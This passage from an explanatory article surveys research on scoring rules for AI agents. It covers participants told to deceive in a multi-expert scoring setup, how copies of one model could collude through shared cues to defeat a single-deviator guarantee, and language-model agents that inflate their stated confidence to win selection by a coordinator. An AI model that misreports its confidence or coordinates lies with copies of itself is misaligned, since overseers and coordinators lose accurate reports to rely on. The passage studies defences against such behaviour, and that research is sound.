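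Both theorems apply to a single participant who lies while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem but report some first results with four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when two or three were. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured honesty when two participants were deceptive, but gave mixed results across subjects when three were. Even then, a participant who switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same lowered its own score on average.

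These participants had instructions to deceive but didn't coordinate their lies. Real colluders could agree on the same false answer or rely on a simple shared cue, such as the wording of the question. Copies of one model could do this especially easily, since they tend to notice the same cues. If developers trained the copies together on this score, they would all change at once, so a theorem about one participant changing alone wouldn't apply.

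### Confidence as a bid for selection

In systems with several AI agents, a coordinator often uses only the answers given with the highest confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that benefit from being selected. Like managers who want their projects approved, these agents can gain by slightly exaggerating their confidence, even under a Brier score.

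The proposed remedy, *audited pivot scoring*, combines Boutilier's deduction for the expert's stake with a VCG payment. Suppose one place is available and selection is worth 1 point to an agent. The agent's answer has a 0.60 probability of being correct, and its only rival reports 0.65. Under the Brier score alone, reporting 0.66 instead of 0.60 lowers the agent's expected score by 0.0036 points but wins it the place. Under the full rule, the coordinator also deducts the 1 point that selection is worth, subtracts 0.65 for displacing the rival, and adds 1 point if the agent's answer proves correct, or 0.60 on average. Exaggerating therefore loses the agent an average of 0.05 points in addition to the Brier penalty.

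The coordinator checks only a random share of answers and, as in Chen and Kash's scheme, scales up the payments that depend on a check. When it checked one answer in ten, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as when it checked every answer.

Zhou and colleagues first used a program to find the report that maximized an agent's expected payoff in 50 artificial cases where the honest report was close to the cut-off. Among agents whose honest reports fell just short, the payoff-maximizing report crossed the cut-off in 100 percent of cases when the payoff depended only on selection, 28 percent with a Brier score and 0 percent with the full rule. These percentages describe the incentives, not the behaviour of any language model. The 28 percent figure depends on how large the score is compared with the benefit of selection.

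A separate experiment tested actual models on 200 web-search questions, with six agents competing for two places. The models were given a description of the payoffs but were not trained on them. When the only reward was for being selected, they raised their confidence by 22 percentage points compared with being asked again, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. With a Brier score, the rise was 7 points and 51.6 percent crossed.

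In another experiment, the models could use a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report without marking the highest. Under the Brier score, 75.3 percent crossed the cut-off. Under Boutilier's simpler remedy, which has no VCG payment, 2.1 percent did, and under the full rule 0.8 percent did. The simpler remedy reproduced the honest selection in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 85.5 percent for the full rule. For models that can see their payoffs, most of the improvement therefore seems to come from cancelling the benefit of selection rather than from the VCG payment.

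The VCG payment matters more when agents or designers make mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the computed payoffs, the wrong agents were selected in 11.2 percent of cases under the full rule and 18.6 percent under the simpler one. Both rules are also sensitive to the designer's estimate of what selection is worth. In computed cases where that estimate was off by 5 percent, the full rule reproduced the honest selection 46.5 percent of the time, and the simpler rule did so about 15 percent of the time.
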